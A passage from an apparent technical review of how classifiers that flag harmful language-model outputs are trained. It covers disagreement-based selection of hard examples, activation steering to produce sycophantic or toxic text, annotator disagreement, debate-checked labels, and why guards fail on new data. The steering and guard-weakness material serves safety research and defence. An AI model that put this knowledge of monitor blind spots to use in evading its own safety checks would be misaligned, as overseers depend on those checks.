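Each stage doubled the training set, which started with only 600 prompts per category. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more data, since the experiment didn't test adding the same number of real prompts instead. The last row does hold the amount of data constant, and there the checks added between 1 and 5 points. For ModernBERT on BeaverTails, adding unchecked rewrites was worse than adding none.

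These scores also average over four categories of harm, including illegal activities and insulting language, so they mostly measure whether a classifier can tell one kind of harm from another. A classifier could improve at that without getting better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Sorting existing examples by disagreement

Large labeled datasets already contain hard cases, and a developer can find them by running a guard several times on each example. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) both do this. They select boundary examples rather than synthesize them, although a language model writes reasoning for the existing prompts and replies.

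GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, with some randomness, so its verdict can change from one run to the next. The developers treat an example as close to the classifier's boundary if some runs give the right label and others the wrong one. If the guard is right with probability q on each run, the chance of mixed verdicts in three runs is

1 − q³ − (1 − q)³.

The chance of mixed verdicts across three runs is 75% when q is 0.5 and 27% when q is 0.9. It falls to 6% when q is 0.02, as it would be for a confident miss like the advice to put all one's savings into one company's shares. A search for mixed verdicts therefore usually overlooks confident misses, as uncertainty sampling does. The guard would get the savings advice wrong in all three runs 94% of the time. Because the labels are already known here, a developer can find such a miss by looking for examples on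 which the runs agree with each other but disagree with the label.

GuardReasoner uses only the mixed cases, which the guard gets right in some runs and wrong in others. Its training method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferred answer comes from one of the guard's correct runs and the rejected answer from one of its wrong runs, so an example it always gets wrong supplies no preferred answer. Examples with more wrong runs get slightly more weight, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2. To find more mixed cases, the developers also trained three other guards on different parts of the data and added the examples on which their verdicts varied. This resembles the committee method from active learning.

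The search yielded between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs of answers from a training set of 127,544 examples. Training on these pairs raised average F1 on outputs from 78.5 to 79.8 for the smallest guard, from 79.3 to 80.8 for the middle one and from 80.0 to 81.0 for the largest. The gains are small, but they appear at all three sizes and require no new prompts or replies.

DT-Guard, from Ant Group, runs the guard three times on each example and treats the results differently:

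- If all three verdicts are right, the example gets no further training.
- If all three are wrong, the guard trains on the correct answer and an explanation of it.
- If the verdicts are mixed, the guard learns to prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones.

The second group includes the confident misses that GuardReasoner leaves out, along with any examples whose labels are wrong. Training on this group raised average F1 on outputs from 86.0 to 86.3, and then preference training on the mixed cases raised it to 87.0. On prompts, the same two steps raised F1 from 85.9 to 86.5 and then to 88.6. Most of the improvement came from the mixed cases. They may be more useful for training, or preference training may just work better, since each group had its own training method.

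An earlier step made a larger difference on outputs. DT-Guard's developers marked 44,763 examples as borderline because a labeling model disagreed with the original label and then gave inconsistent answers when asked again. Average F1 on outputs was 84.8 when no training examples included written reasoning, 83.9 when a random half of them did, and 86.0 when every borderline example and half of the others did. After training, DT-Guard gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning.

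Sorting avoids the problem of models refusing to write harmful text, but it can't find a kind of harm that the dataset lacks. For example, if nobody has collected replies that do harm by leaving something out, repeated runs won't find any. The results reported for both systems are also averages over general benchmarks, so a one-point gain could come entirely from examples of fairly obvious harm.

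### Changing the model from the inside

The last approach, activation steering, gets a model to produce harmful outputs without prompting it for them. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that many traits, such as honesty or toxicity, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these states. A program can find the direction for a trait and shift the hidden states along it as the model writes.

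The simplest way to find the direction is to take N pairs of texts, each with one text that shows the trait (x⁺) and one that doesn't (x⁻), and average the differences between their hidden states:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

While the model writes, the program replaces each hidden state h with

h + λv,

where λ sets the strength of the push. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for texts with the trait and (1, 2) for texts without it. The steering vector v would be (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, a state of (1, 1) would become (2, 0.5).

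Deshpande and colleagues needed only 128 pairs in their experiments, so the method suits harms for which few examples exist. They paired the texts at random, which doesn't affect v because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. However, these are not matched pairs in the earlier sense. If the texts with the trait also tend to be longer or to cover other topics, the vector will include those differences too.

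Deshpande and colleagues tested four kinds of bad output: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), toxicity, and unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document or adding claims it doesn't support). In each training set, they replaced the real bad outputs with steered ones and kept the real good outputs. They trained a classifier on this mixture and tested it on real outputs. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on the original data and on bad outputs obtained by prompting.

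The main experiment steered every layer of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model. It used four ways of computing v at seven strengths each, for a total of 28 settings for each kind of output. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC on real outputs.

| Kind of bad output | Original data | Prompting | Best steering setting | Settings that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
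| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steering setting beat prompting for sycophancy, unfaithfulness and hallucination, but no setting did for toxicity. The evidence is convincing only for sycophancy and unfaithfulness, because the lead on hallucination is tiny and the table compares the best of 28 steering attempts with a single prompting run. Of 24 further settings that steered a single layer to produce unfaithful outputs, 12 beat prompting. In all, 41 of 136 steering settings (about 30%) beat prompting.

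Toxicity was also the hardest trait to steer. Steering more strongly only slightly raised the toxicity ratings that a language model gave the outputs. Every steered output counted as bad in the experiment, so many of the "toxic" training examples may have been harmless.

Real data was better than steered data in every case. A developer would normally add steered outputs to the real ones, but classifiers trained on the combined data scored close to those trained on the original data alone, regardless of how good the steering was. Steering is therefore most promising when real bad outputs are almost unavailable.

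### Why stronger steering can make worse data

Across settings, outputs that showed the trait more successfully tended to produce worse classifiers. A stronger push usually made the trait clearer, but with the simple average-difference vector, the AUROC of the unfaithfulness classifier fell from 0.693 at λ = 0.4 to 0.569 at λ = 1.0, not far above guessing. For hallucination, it fell from 0.988 to 0.645.

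Deshpande and colleagues trace this partly to a loss of diversity. The program pushes every output in the same direction, so the outputs become more alike. They measured diversity by how much a whole collection of outputs shrank when compressed, since repeated phrases compress well. For seven of the eight combinations of model and trait, stronger steering made the collection less diverse.

Suppose a developer steers a model to produce 800 sycophantic replies, and 600 of them open by praising the user's insight. Rating the replies one at a time reveals no problem, because each is a good example of sycophancy. But a classifier can get those 600 right just by detecting praise, and it would then miss a subtler real reply that politely leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. Steering can also make length a shortcut, because stronger steering mostly shortened the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter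 model and lengthened those of a 32-billion-parameter one.

Strong steering also makes text less coherent, and the experiment can't fully separate this effect from the loss of diversity. The researchers recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of the scores for trait expression, coherence and diversity. A harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63. This measure correlated with the classifier's AUROC for every trait, but never above 0.49 in the main experiment. For unfaithfulness, its correlation was at most 0.27, while that of coherence alone reached 0.60, so incoherent text may have hurt the classifier more than repetitive text did for that trait.

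A larger model didn't help. In 16 comparisons of the combined score, the 7-billion-parameter model did significantly better in eight and the 32-billion-parameter model in two. The two models belong to the same family, so the pattern may not hold for other families.

### What λ says about the boundary

Steering does not guarantee boundary examples. The program does not use the classifier that the developer wants to improve, and strong steering can produce harm that anyone would recognize. For a single prompt, increasing λ from zero may move the output roughly from harmless, through borderline, to blatantly harmful. If the model's reply is harmless at λ = 0 and harmful at λ = 1, it must switch at least once in between.

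But the switch will come at different strengths for different prompts. A question that already invites flattery needs a smaller push than one about arithmetic. The meaning of a given λ also depends on the length of v and on how many layers the program changes. The experiments used values of 0.4 to 1.0 when steering all layers, but 7 to 19 when steering one. Also, λ measures a push inside the model that writes the text, while the classifier's boundary depends on the scores of another model. The classifier could confidently miss a harmful output from a weak push, and it could score an output from a strong push close to the threshold because the text is garbled.

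A developer could look for the point where replies turn harmful by steering the model at several strengths on the same prompt and keeping the last harmless reply and the first harmful one. These would form something like a matched pair, and if the replies switched only once, bisection would find the switch with few labels. Deshpande and colleagues did not try this. They generated one reply per prompt for the training data and left out strengths below 0.4, because those replies were close to what the model writes without steering. Their model also chose its words with some randomness, so a reply at λ = 0.5 could be harmful and the next one, at 0.6, harmless. The developer would have to label the replies one by one, and those nearest the switch would be the hardest to label.

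## Who decides the label when a case is close?

Labels are least reliable near the policy boundary, which is also where developers most want examples. A generated text may not match the label the developer asked for, the policy may not specify how to label it, or people who understand the policy may still disagree. A developer who treats all three cases as mistakes may discard the most useful examples or train the classifier on one group's opinion.

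### Why hard examples collect wrong labels

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three small classifiers and used their average harm score to find uncertain prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, keeping those that scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then labeled 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with the original label on 27.5%, changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Training on the new labels raised a classifier's average F1 on other data from 0.800 to 0.811, so the new labels were probably slightly better.

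The students also disagreed with each other. On the 225 prompts that more than one of them labeled, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is how often two annotators agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If harmful and safe labels are equally common, p_e is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.55 means two annotators disagree on 22.5% of prompts. Two annotators who each independently made errors 13% of the time would disagree about that often. In the bisection example, an error rate of 10% nearly doubled the number of labels needed.

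Those examples were prompts, and people seem to agree even less about replies. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, the average kappa for replies was 0.31, and annotators disputed 143 of 525 prompt-reply pairs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, also had lower agreement on replies than on prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 prompt-reply pairs as harmful and another marked 103.

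Searching for a classifier's mistakes also turns up mislabeled examples, because a correct verdict looks like a mistake when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 images that people had already relabeled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among images where one ordinary classifier disagreed with the original label, and 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers did.

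The share of wrong labels among the examples a search finds is

θ = πc / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of mislabeled examples that the search finds, and f is the share of all examples that it finds. The strictest search found 3.8% of the images but about 21% of the mislabeled ones, so θ is 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038, or about 61%. It found less than 2% of the correctly labeled images.

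The exact figures won't carry over from images to harmful text, but the same thing can happen in any search for confident misses.

### Telling the causes apart

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement between annotators to mistakes, unclear policies and differing values. With synthetic examples, the generator can make mistakes too. Each cause has its own remedy:

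| Cause | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The generator missed its target | A model asked for reckless financial advice writes sensible advice, which enters the dataset labeled harmful | Check the text against the label, then rewrite or discard it |
| The policy is unclear | The policy forbids health advice but doesn't say whether explaining how a drug works counts | Decide, and rewrite the policy |
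| Reasonable people disagree | Annotators agree on what the rule against deceiving customers means, but not on whether "places are going fast" deceives anyone | Keep the disagreement in the data |

To tell these causes apart in real data, Oesterling and colleagues used 350 conversations between people and a language model, each rated by 123 annotators. They fitted a short list of rules to each annotator's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators had marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply. Clearer instructions would help prevent this mistake. Others had objected to replies that changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts accepted such replies, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

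Unclear wording and differing values can be hard to separate. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it should follow.

### A debate over each label

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, describe a system that generates close cases and checks whether each one matches its target label. Levi also worked on the earlier system that used hard examples to improve a classifier's written instructions. BARRED starts with a description of the task, such as deciding whether a reply contains health advice, and 10 to 30 unlabeled examples. It then works as follows:

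1. A language model splits the task into dimensions, which are features that could affect the label. For each dimension, it lists specific variants, such as a reply that describes the typical symptoms of a condition.
2. The program randomly picks a dimension, a variant and a target label. Each label is equally likely, so the dataset is roughly balanced.
3. The model writes a text that fits these choices and is difficult to classify, and gives its reasons for the label.
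4. A second copy of the model acts as an advocate, which always argues for the target label. Two more copies act as judges. If the judges don't both choose the target label, they receive the other arguments and vote once more.
5. If both judges choose the target label in either round, the program accepts the example. Otherwise, the generator revises the text in light of the judges' objections, and the debate starts again. The program discards the example after a set number of failed revisions.

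One debate was about a reply to a user who asked what a vaccine adjuvant is and how it works in flu vaccines. The reply explained that adjuvants strengthen the immune response and named several. The target label was "no health advice". The advocate argued that the reply only gave information, with no recommendations or doses. One judge agreed. The other first voted for "health advice", on a lenient reading of borderline cases, but changed its vote in the second round because health advice usually tells people what to do. The program accepted the example.

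This was a reasonable outcome, but the generator had not clearly made a mistake. The judges disagreed about what "health advice" means, and the debate settled the question for one example without changing the task description. Another debate could settle a similar case the other way.

The system also catches obvious errors. For a task about protecting employees' privacy, the generator had to write a reply that didn't disclose any employee's location, but its first attempt gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label, and the revised reply gave the coordinates of service centers instead.

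To test how much the checking contributed, Mazza and Levi trained classifiers on examples prepared in different ways. In the last row of the table, a single model criticized and revised its own examples.

| Training examples | Accuracy, human-labeled tests | Accuracy, synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|
| With debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With no check | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| With self-revision | 0.53 | 0.65 |

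Guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced test, so the classifier learned very little from the unchecked examples. Mazza and Levi suggest that self-revision failed because a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgment. Their human-labeled tests had only 112 to 200 items per task, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.53 could be due to chance. The 27-point gain from debate is too large to be explained that way.

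The comparison shows that checking matters, but not that the checkers have to debate. BARRED also revises and discards examples, and Mazza and Levi didn't test a version in which two judges simply voted. On another task, checking whether a plan followed its instructions, both judges immediately backed the target label in almost 70% of 1,350 debates, so a simple vote would have accepted those examples too.

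### What the judges can miss

GPT-5-mini served as generator, advocate and judge. If it misapplies a rule, it can generate a mislabeled example that both judges accept. Only the target label has an advocate, so a judge may also change its vote because it is outnumbered. Results on human-labeled tests suggest that such errors didn't ruin the training data, but those tests covered narrow tasks such as spotting repeated messages, and most subtle harms are harder to define.

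A judge's verdict can also depend on how the policy is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rewrote the policies given to models that judge AI agents' behavior. Between 53% and 72% of the resulting changes in verdict involved ambiguous cases or rewrites that might have slightly altered the meaning. But 18% to 43% involved clear cases and equivalent wording. In one of these cases, the verdict flipped because an irrelevant exception had moved to the start of the policy.

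Even when the judges are right to object, the revision may move the example away from the boundary. Another BARRED example, with the target label "not health advice", was a reply describing how the symptoms of bacterial and viral conjunctivitis (an eye infection) differ. The judges stayed split after both rounds. The revised reply named the types of infection but left out nearly all the symptoms. It fits the label better, but it no longer tests whether describing symptoms counts as advice.

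Discarding disputed examples has a similar effect. Suppose a generator writes 700 clear examples and 300 close ones, and the judges accept 95% of the clear ones but only half of the close ones. The share of close examples falls from 30% to 18%, and the ones that remain are probably the easiest, which partly explains why the labels look cleaner.

That may help explain why some synthetic datasets have very few errors. Reviewers for *ATBench* (2026), a test set of AI agents' actions, checked all 1,000 examples that had passed automatic filters. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts, but 165 of the more detailed labels, such as what kind of failure had occurred.

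A developer can send disputed cases to people instead of discarding them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a dataset relabeled this way. The developers accepted a label if three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories of harm, which settled 20,133 examples. Human annotators labeled the rest, using strict definitions and standard examples. This method keeps close cases in the dataset, but people need a clear policy as much as models do.

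### Rewriting an unclear policy

Even detailed policies have gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), a model judge could not decide whether some replies complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The rules didn't make clear whether a disclaimer was enough to make a reply to a sensitive request safe, so more votes from the same judge wouldn't settle the label.

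In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, studied how often the site's written rules leave room for disagreement. They examined 6,760 cases in which a classifier and a human moderator disagreed about whether to remove a human-written post. A separate language model rated the classifier's decision as at least plausibly supported by the rules in 80.6% of them. "Plausibly" is a generous standard, and the model may have applied it too readily, but the result suggests that many apparent errors come from rules that leave room for disagreement.

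O'Herlihy and Català had the model check 37,286 decisions against shorter and longer versions of the same community's rules, and the longer versions reduced the share it classified as ambiguous by 10.8 percentage points. Rules can also conflict, and a policy can specify which one takes priority. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that revising two sets of rules in this way made judgments consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios where they had been inconsistent. The revisions had the opposite effect in 4.0%.

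But more detailed instructions can lead models to agree on the wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had several models judge which rules an automatic checker could enforce, then added a decision procedure and worked examples to their instructions. For the EU's AI Act, the share of rules on which the models disagreed fell by 30.9 percentage points, but their answers moved further from the correct ones. For rules on AI agents, the share stayed at 33%. A developer who revises a policy should therefore test it on cases that people have labeled carefully, as well as measure how often the models agree.

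### Keeping the disagreement

Some disagreements remain after everyone understands the rules. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a reply that suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education tended to call it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe. A majority vote would adopt the view of whichever group had more annotators. The researchers found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority labeled safe. They caution that these group patterns don't show what causes the differences or predict any one person's view.

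The simplest way to preserve such differences is to store every annotator's label, not just the majority label. A developer can then train a classifier to predict each annotator's label separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) does this for hateful and offensive posts, using a shared language model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. An operator still has to show or block each reply, but can decide how much weight to give each group's objections.

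### Counting doubt as harm

The Redwood team chose a simpler method and counted "Unsure" as injurious. Whether that is sensible depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If a reply is harmful with probability q, blocking it has the lower expected cost when

q × (cost of a miss) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a reply has a 20% chance of being harmful, blocking it is better only if missing a harmful reply is more than four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be true of instructions for making a weapon, but probably not of a slightly pushy advertisement. Labeling all doubtful examples "harmful" in the training data treats both cases the same way. It also hides the doubt from an operator who would have preferred to treat them differently.

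### A middle label

Some guard models have a third verdict for doubtful cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. An operator can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Few training examples were labeled "controversial" to begin with, so the developers used classifiers to find more. They split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on one half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. They then ran both on the other half and labeled an example "controversial" if the verdicts conflicted. They swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label therefore marks examples near a classifier's boundary, which may not be the ones that people disagree about.

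The choice of mode can matter a great deal. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest Qwen3Guard model.

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 65.1 | 77.7 |
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | 66.5 | 77.6 |
| Aegis, prompts | 90.8 | 76.9 |
| HarmBench, replies | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| XSTest, replies | 89.7 | 91.3 |
| WildGuardTest, replies | 76.3 | 77.3 |

Strict mode scores 14 points higher on the Aegis prompts and 13 points lower on the ToxicChat prompts, so the two datasets evidently have different thresholds for harm. The gap between modes is much smaller for replies. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each test set. This overstates the model's performance, because an operator has to choose a mode before knowing the correct labels.

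A middle label also makes annotators draw two boundaries instead of one, between "safe" and "doubtful" and between "doubtful" and "harmful". In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, annotators agreed much less often on the middle label, "Sensitive", than on "Safe" or "Harmful", partly because the developers also used "Sensitive" when no label had a majority.

The middle category can mix very different cases too. CourtGuard (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply from 1 to 3 for breaking a policy and from 1 to 3 for practical danger, and labels a total of 4 "borderline". That label covers both a reply that is moderately worrying on each count (2 + 2) and one that breaks no rule but is very dangerous (1 + 3). In the second case, the developer probably needs to fix the policy.

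### Graded labels

A graded label records how strong the doubt is. The students in the study by Ferrao and colleagues chose between "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful", although the researchers reduced these to two labels for training. Another method is to use the share of annotators who consider a text harmful. If three out of five do, the label y is 0.6, and training minimizes

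−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p is the classifier's score. This loss is lowest when p equals y, so the classifier learns to give the text a score of 0.6. With a majority vote, y would be 1, and training would keep pushing the score toward certainty.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari et al., 2025) compared the two methods on three datasets with many labels per item, covering tasks such as judging politeness and recognizing ambiguous images. Models trained on the spread of labels were at least as accurate on all three and were more often uncertain about items people disagreed on. None of the datasets concerned harm, but the method suits an output classifier because an operator can choose a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is.

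However, using the share of votes as a label requires several annotators per example, and asking five people about every synthetic example would be expensive. Votes from several language models are cheaper, but they measure disagreement among models, not people. A label of 0.6 also doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. If two of the five misread the task, training on that label builds their mistake into the classifier.

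### Mislabeled benchmarks

Labels in test sets have the same problems, which makes it hard to tell whether boundary examples have helped. Suleymanov and colleagues examined cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the labels in public safety benchmarks, and changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in their ToxicChat sample.

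Many of the original labels weren't mistakes under the benchmark's own policy. For example, ToxicChat's labels partly reflect whether the user's message was toxic, while the auditors judged the model's reply, which was sometimes empty. Suleymanov and colleagues note that the label changes often reflect policy differences or borderline cases.

The new labels raised WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.53 to 0.66, although WildGuard hadn't changed. One version of CourtGuard rose from 0.58 to 0.78, but it had an advantage because the auditors checked only the labels that differed from CourtGuard's, so any errors it shared with the benchmark remained. Both changes are far larger than GuardReasoner's gain of about one point, which could come from matching a benchmark's labels more closely without detecting any more harm.

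## Does the training carry over to harm the examples did not cover?

Most of the gains reported so far come from tests that resemble the training data. Often the same workers or the same language model wrote both. An operator needs to know whether the classifier will also catch harm that nobody put in the training set, and whether it will leave ordinary text alone. That depends on four kinds of transfer, each with its own test:

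| From | To | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Real text | Results on real outputs from models that played no part in making the training data |
| One kind of harm or field | Another | Results on a kind of harm that the developer removed entirely from training |
| Close cases | Blatant ones | A separate score for blatant harm, compared with training on as many ordinary examples |
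| The training mix | Ordinary harmless traffic | The false positive rate on a large random sample of traffic, at the operator's threshold |

A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail another. Researchers have rarely run any of them on language model outputs, so some of the best evidence comes from related tasks.

### A randomized trial

Training on adversarial examples might teach a model something general, or it might only prepare the model for more adversarial examples. Kaushik, who also led the film review experiment, tested this with Kiela and other colleagues in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They had 741 crowd workers write questions about Wikipedia passages, randomly assigning some to fool BERT, some to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the rest to write questions with no model involved. Workers in the first two groups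 earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each on the same passages. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of everything the same workers wrote, including failed attempts. The last contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a third model, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

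| Test questions | Trained on successful attempts | Trained on random attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (numerical reasoning, also adversarial) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial questions but hurt almost everywhere else. On 11 of 12 outside datasets, all but DROP, models trained on ordinary questions did better than models trained on questions that had fooled BERT. Adding 23,100 existing questions to the training data narrowed the gap for randomly sampled attempts to fool BERT, but hardly narrowed it for successful attempts. With those questions added, the model scored 33.9% on NewsQA when trained on successful attempts and 44.2% when trained on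 ordinary questions.

This is probably because the bonus changed what people wrote about. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates and people, so workers trying to fool it switched to other subjects. In equally large samples, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts and 50 of the successful ones. Something similar could happen with a harm classifier. If it reliably catches threats, attackers will stop writing them, and a classifier trained only on the successful attacks will have very few threats to learn from.

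### More rounds

One round of attacks may not be enough. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). Workers wrote statements about a passage, and the model had to decide whether each statement followed from it. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set contained about 1,000 statements that five experts in the field and three of the researchers wrote without a model.

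For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By the end, the statements written against the retrained model produced the best one. It reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

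However, all the training and test statements were about the same ten passages, with roughly 700 training statements for each. On two datasets with other passages, all three models did only about as well after twenty rounds as the model they had started from.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, applied the method to hate speech written by people. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed the label of another entry. The table shows F1 scores on each round's test set. About half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

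| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The classifier trained only on round 1 was excellent on that round but worse than the public-data classifier on rounds 3 and 4. The one trained on all the data from before round 4 scored 76.0 on round 4, so training on a variety of rounds did carry over to new attacks.

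Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 short test statements, rose from 60% to 95%. But HateCheck is not fully independent of the training data. Before round 2, the annotators received a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap is a risk. Two of the four researchers also helped write HateCheck.

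These apparently contradictory results make sense if training helps where the examples cover the test. One round of attacks narrowed the range of questions, while twenty rounds widened it, but only within ten passages. The hate speech project kept nearly 469,000 public posts in its training data and gave annotators new instructions each round, such as drawing on real hate sites or concentrating on one targeted group. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) makes a similar argument about probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states.

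### From synthetic text to real text

The most direct evidence about outputs comes from the steering experiments described earlier. Classifiers trained on steered outputs did worse on real bad outputs than classifiers trained on real ones, though the difference was tiny for hallucination.

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human-written and machine-written examples on a related task, detecting sexism and hate speech in people's posts. They trained classifiers on equal amounts of data, replacing some of the original texts with edits meant to reverse the label. People wrote some of the edits, and ChatGPT and two weaker models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, wrote the others. The researchers then tested the classifiers on posts from other sources, including Reddit and Gab.

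Training on human edits lowered classifiers' scores on texts from the original source but raised them on nearly every outside dataset. Human edits were the best training data for hate speech, with ChatGPT's edits close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Classifiers trained on edits from the two weaker models did poorly on outside data.

The machine edits often had the wrong label. Sen and colleagues assumed in training that every edit had reversed the label, then checked 600 machine edits by hand. The correct label had stayed the same in 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits. Flan-T5, for example, turned a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks into a claim that they are less willing, which is still a sexist generalization. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits.

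ChatGPT also changed more words per hate speech edit than people did, an average of 14.5 compared with 6.7. Its edits were easier for the classifier to learn and were probably further from the policy boundary. Current models are far more capable than the 2023 version of ChatGPT and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Test data can also hide poor transfer if it leaves out borderline cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on outside data, including real dialogues. The probes detect whether a conversation is high-stakes, not whether it is harmful. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it generate varied situations first. But they also used GPT-4o to label the test conversations, and they discarded the ambiguous ones. A good score on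 such a test is evidence of transfer to real text, but not to real borderline cases.

### Learning the marks of synthetic text

A classifier can do well on synthetic examples by recognizing how they were made. Suppose one model writes 1,000 harmful replies and another writes 1,000 harmless ones. The first model begins 700 of its replies with "Certainly", and the second begins 100 that way. A classifier that flags every reply beginning with "Certainly" gets 1,600 of the 2,000 right, or 80%, without learning anything about harm. It will also score about 80% on new test replies from the same two models. If harmful and harmless replies begin with "Certainly" equally often in real outputs, the classifier will do no better than guessing on them.

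Examples written by people also contain their writers' habits. In round 2 of the hate speech project, annotators reused templates that named a group and then a bad quality, changing only the group. The classifier learned these easily, so the researchers banned the templates. The classifier also scored substantially lower on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data.

One way developers can check for this problem is to train a second classifier to predict where each text came from. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, and the classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to predict the label.

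This shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the original classifier uses it. To test whether it does, Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. A probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary testing to 0.912 when its test dataset was left out of training. The chance of ranking a benign prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC also fell substantially on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets were not the only cause.

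A developer of synthetic examples can do the same by leaving out everything that one generator wrote. Using unpublished test items also helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that public benchmark items may have leaked into guards' training data.

Fomin also looked for the features responsible. If feature j has weight w_j in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) when dataset i is missing, its retention is

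r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

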